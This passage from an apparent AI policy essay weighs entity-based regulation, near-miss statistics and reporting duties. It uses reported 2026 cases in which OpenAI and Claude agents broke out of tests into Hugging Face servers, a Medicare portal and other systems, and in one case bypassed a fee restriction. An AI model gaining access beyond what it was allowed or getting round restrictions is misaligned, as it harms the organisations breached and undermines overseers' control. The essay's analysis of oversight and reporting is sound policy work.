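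A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They worry more about small companies. If the cost of building a model with a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. Many companies below the spending threshold could then build one.

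They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would invest heavily in resilience, which would probably require frontier models for defence. Somebody would still have to regulate the companies that make those models, so resilience and entity-based regulation are complements more than rivals.

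Regulating the company also leaves open what it must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, but they don't choose between them. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law, could write the detailed requirements. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Such a body might revise its rules faster than a legislature could, but critics fear that the industry would control it.

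### Can the 2026 incidents serve as near-miss data?

There is no record of how often AI catastrophes happen. The best substitute may be a record of smaller incidents, which developers began to publish in 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company called the breach a "warning shot" to the world.

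The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that the milder cases had minimal real-world impact.

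The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare were more like minor collisions than near misses, because unauthorised access is itself a harm. They were near misses only in relation to something much worse. Researchers can still learn from minor collisions if they know how many trips to compare them with.

Anthropic's figures show how much that comparison matters. It found the first three break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Its wider search found four break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included many other kinds of work. Dividing drunk drivers' crashes by everyone's trips would likewise make drunk driving look safe.

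The fact that none of these runs ended in catastrophe isn't very reassuring either. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. For 481 million runs, that is about 1 in 160 million. A developer with a billion similar runs a year could therefore average about six catastrophes a year without contradicting the data. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the absence of disasters so far can't show how much lower it is.

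The records are more useful for identifying conditions that make a break-in more likely. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. The training sometimes rewarded them for it.

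Researchers could study such conditions with the method they used for alcohol. Suppose developers pooled records of 40 break-ins and 400 similar runs without one. If the agent's tools had failed in 24 of the break-ins and 40 of the other runs, the odds ratio would be (24/16) / (40/360), or 13.5, which is higher than the 7.7 for drivers over the limit in Virginia Beach. A regulator could then require developers to stop a run when its tools failed, whether or not the agent had tried to break out.

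The companies currently hold the records, choose what to search for and decide what counts as an incident. A company that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents and may therefore look more dangerous. Even if the records were perfect, the conditions that lead to small break-ins may differ from those that would lead to a catastrophe.

### What developers have to report

The Medicare breach shows how slowly such information can travel. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, and Information Age reports that OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's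 office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and accepts that it should have handled its response better.

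Existing reporting laws might not have helped. California's law excludes deception during a test and several kinds of incident in which nobody is hurt. Reading files from a statistics portal is probably not serious enough to trigger the European duty to report. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, although its government hopes to introduce one in 2027.

A better trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whatever the damage. The developer would have to tell both the victim and a regulator. But if the deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The law would therefore also need to require companies to search their records, which would serve the same purpose as making it an offence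 to refuse a breath test.

Punishing developers for every incident they find would discourage them from searching thoroughly. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These are reasonable responses to a serious breach, but a company that expected them after every failed attempt would have little reason to report one. A waiver like the one aviation regulators offer pilots could protect a developer that reported an agent's failed attempt to break in, while leaving it liable if the agent succeeded.

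### Which AI dangers are like drunk driving?

The AI danger closest to drunk driving is a capable agent running with neither safeguards nor isolation from outside systems. Capability alone is more like a powerful engine. Developers sometimes have to switch off safeguards to test what a model can do, but they lose little by isolating the test properly. One company is usually in charge, the run has a beginning and an end, and logs record what happened. A legislature could make it an offence to run a capable agent without safeguards on a system connected to the internet, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

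The offence could apply even to a developer that wrongly believed its test was isolated, just as a driver who misjudges the effect of three drinks is still over the limit. A prison sentence might be too harsh, since it is easier to make a configuration mistake than to decide to drink, but a fine large enough to make companies check that their tests are isolated would be appropriate.

| AI danger | Where the comparison holds or fails | What might suit it better than an alcohol limit |
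|---|---|---|
| An unsafeguarded agent with access to outside systems | Holds on most points, though the harm is harder to predict | Little else is needed, apart from inspection of logs |
| Help with making biological weapons | Few people need the help, but there is no base rate and the attacker makes a separate choice | Controlled access and tests before release |
| Finding software flaws | Fails on benefit, because defenders need the same ability | Early access for defenders, and faster repairs |
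| Many essential services relying on one model | Fails on the actor, because each user may be acting reasonably | Caps on shared dependence, and backups |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Fails on nearly every point | Monitoring, and political decisions about where to keep people in charge |

Biological weapons are the hardest case to fit into the comparison. Unrestricted access to AI help with them has little benefit and could do enormous harm, and the alcohol limit for drivers is easy to defend for the same reasons. But the evidence for that limit came from crashes, and no government can wait for epidemics to provide similar evidence about AI. A rule would therefore have to depend on expert judgement about how much a model helps someone trying to make such a weapon.
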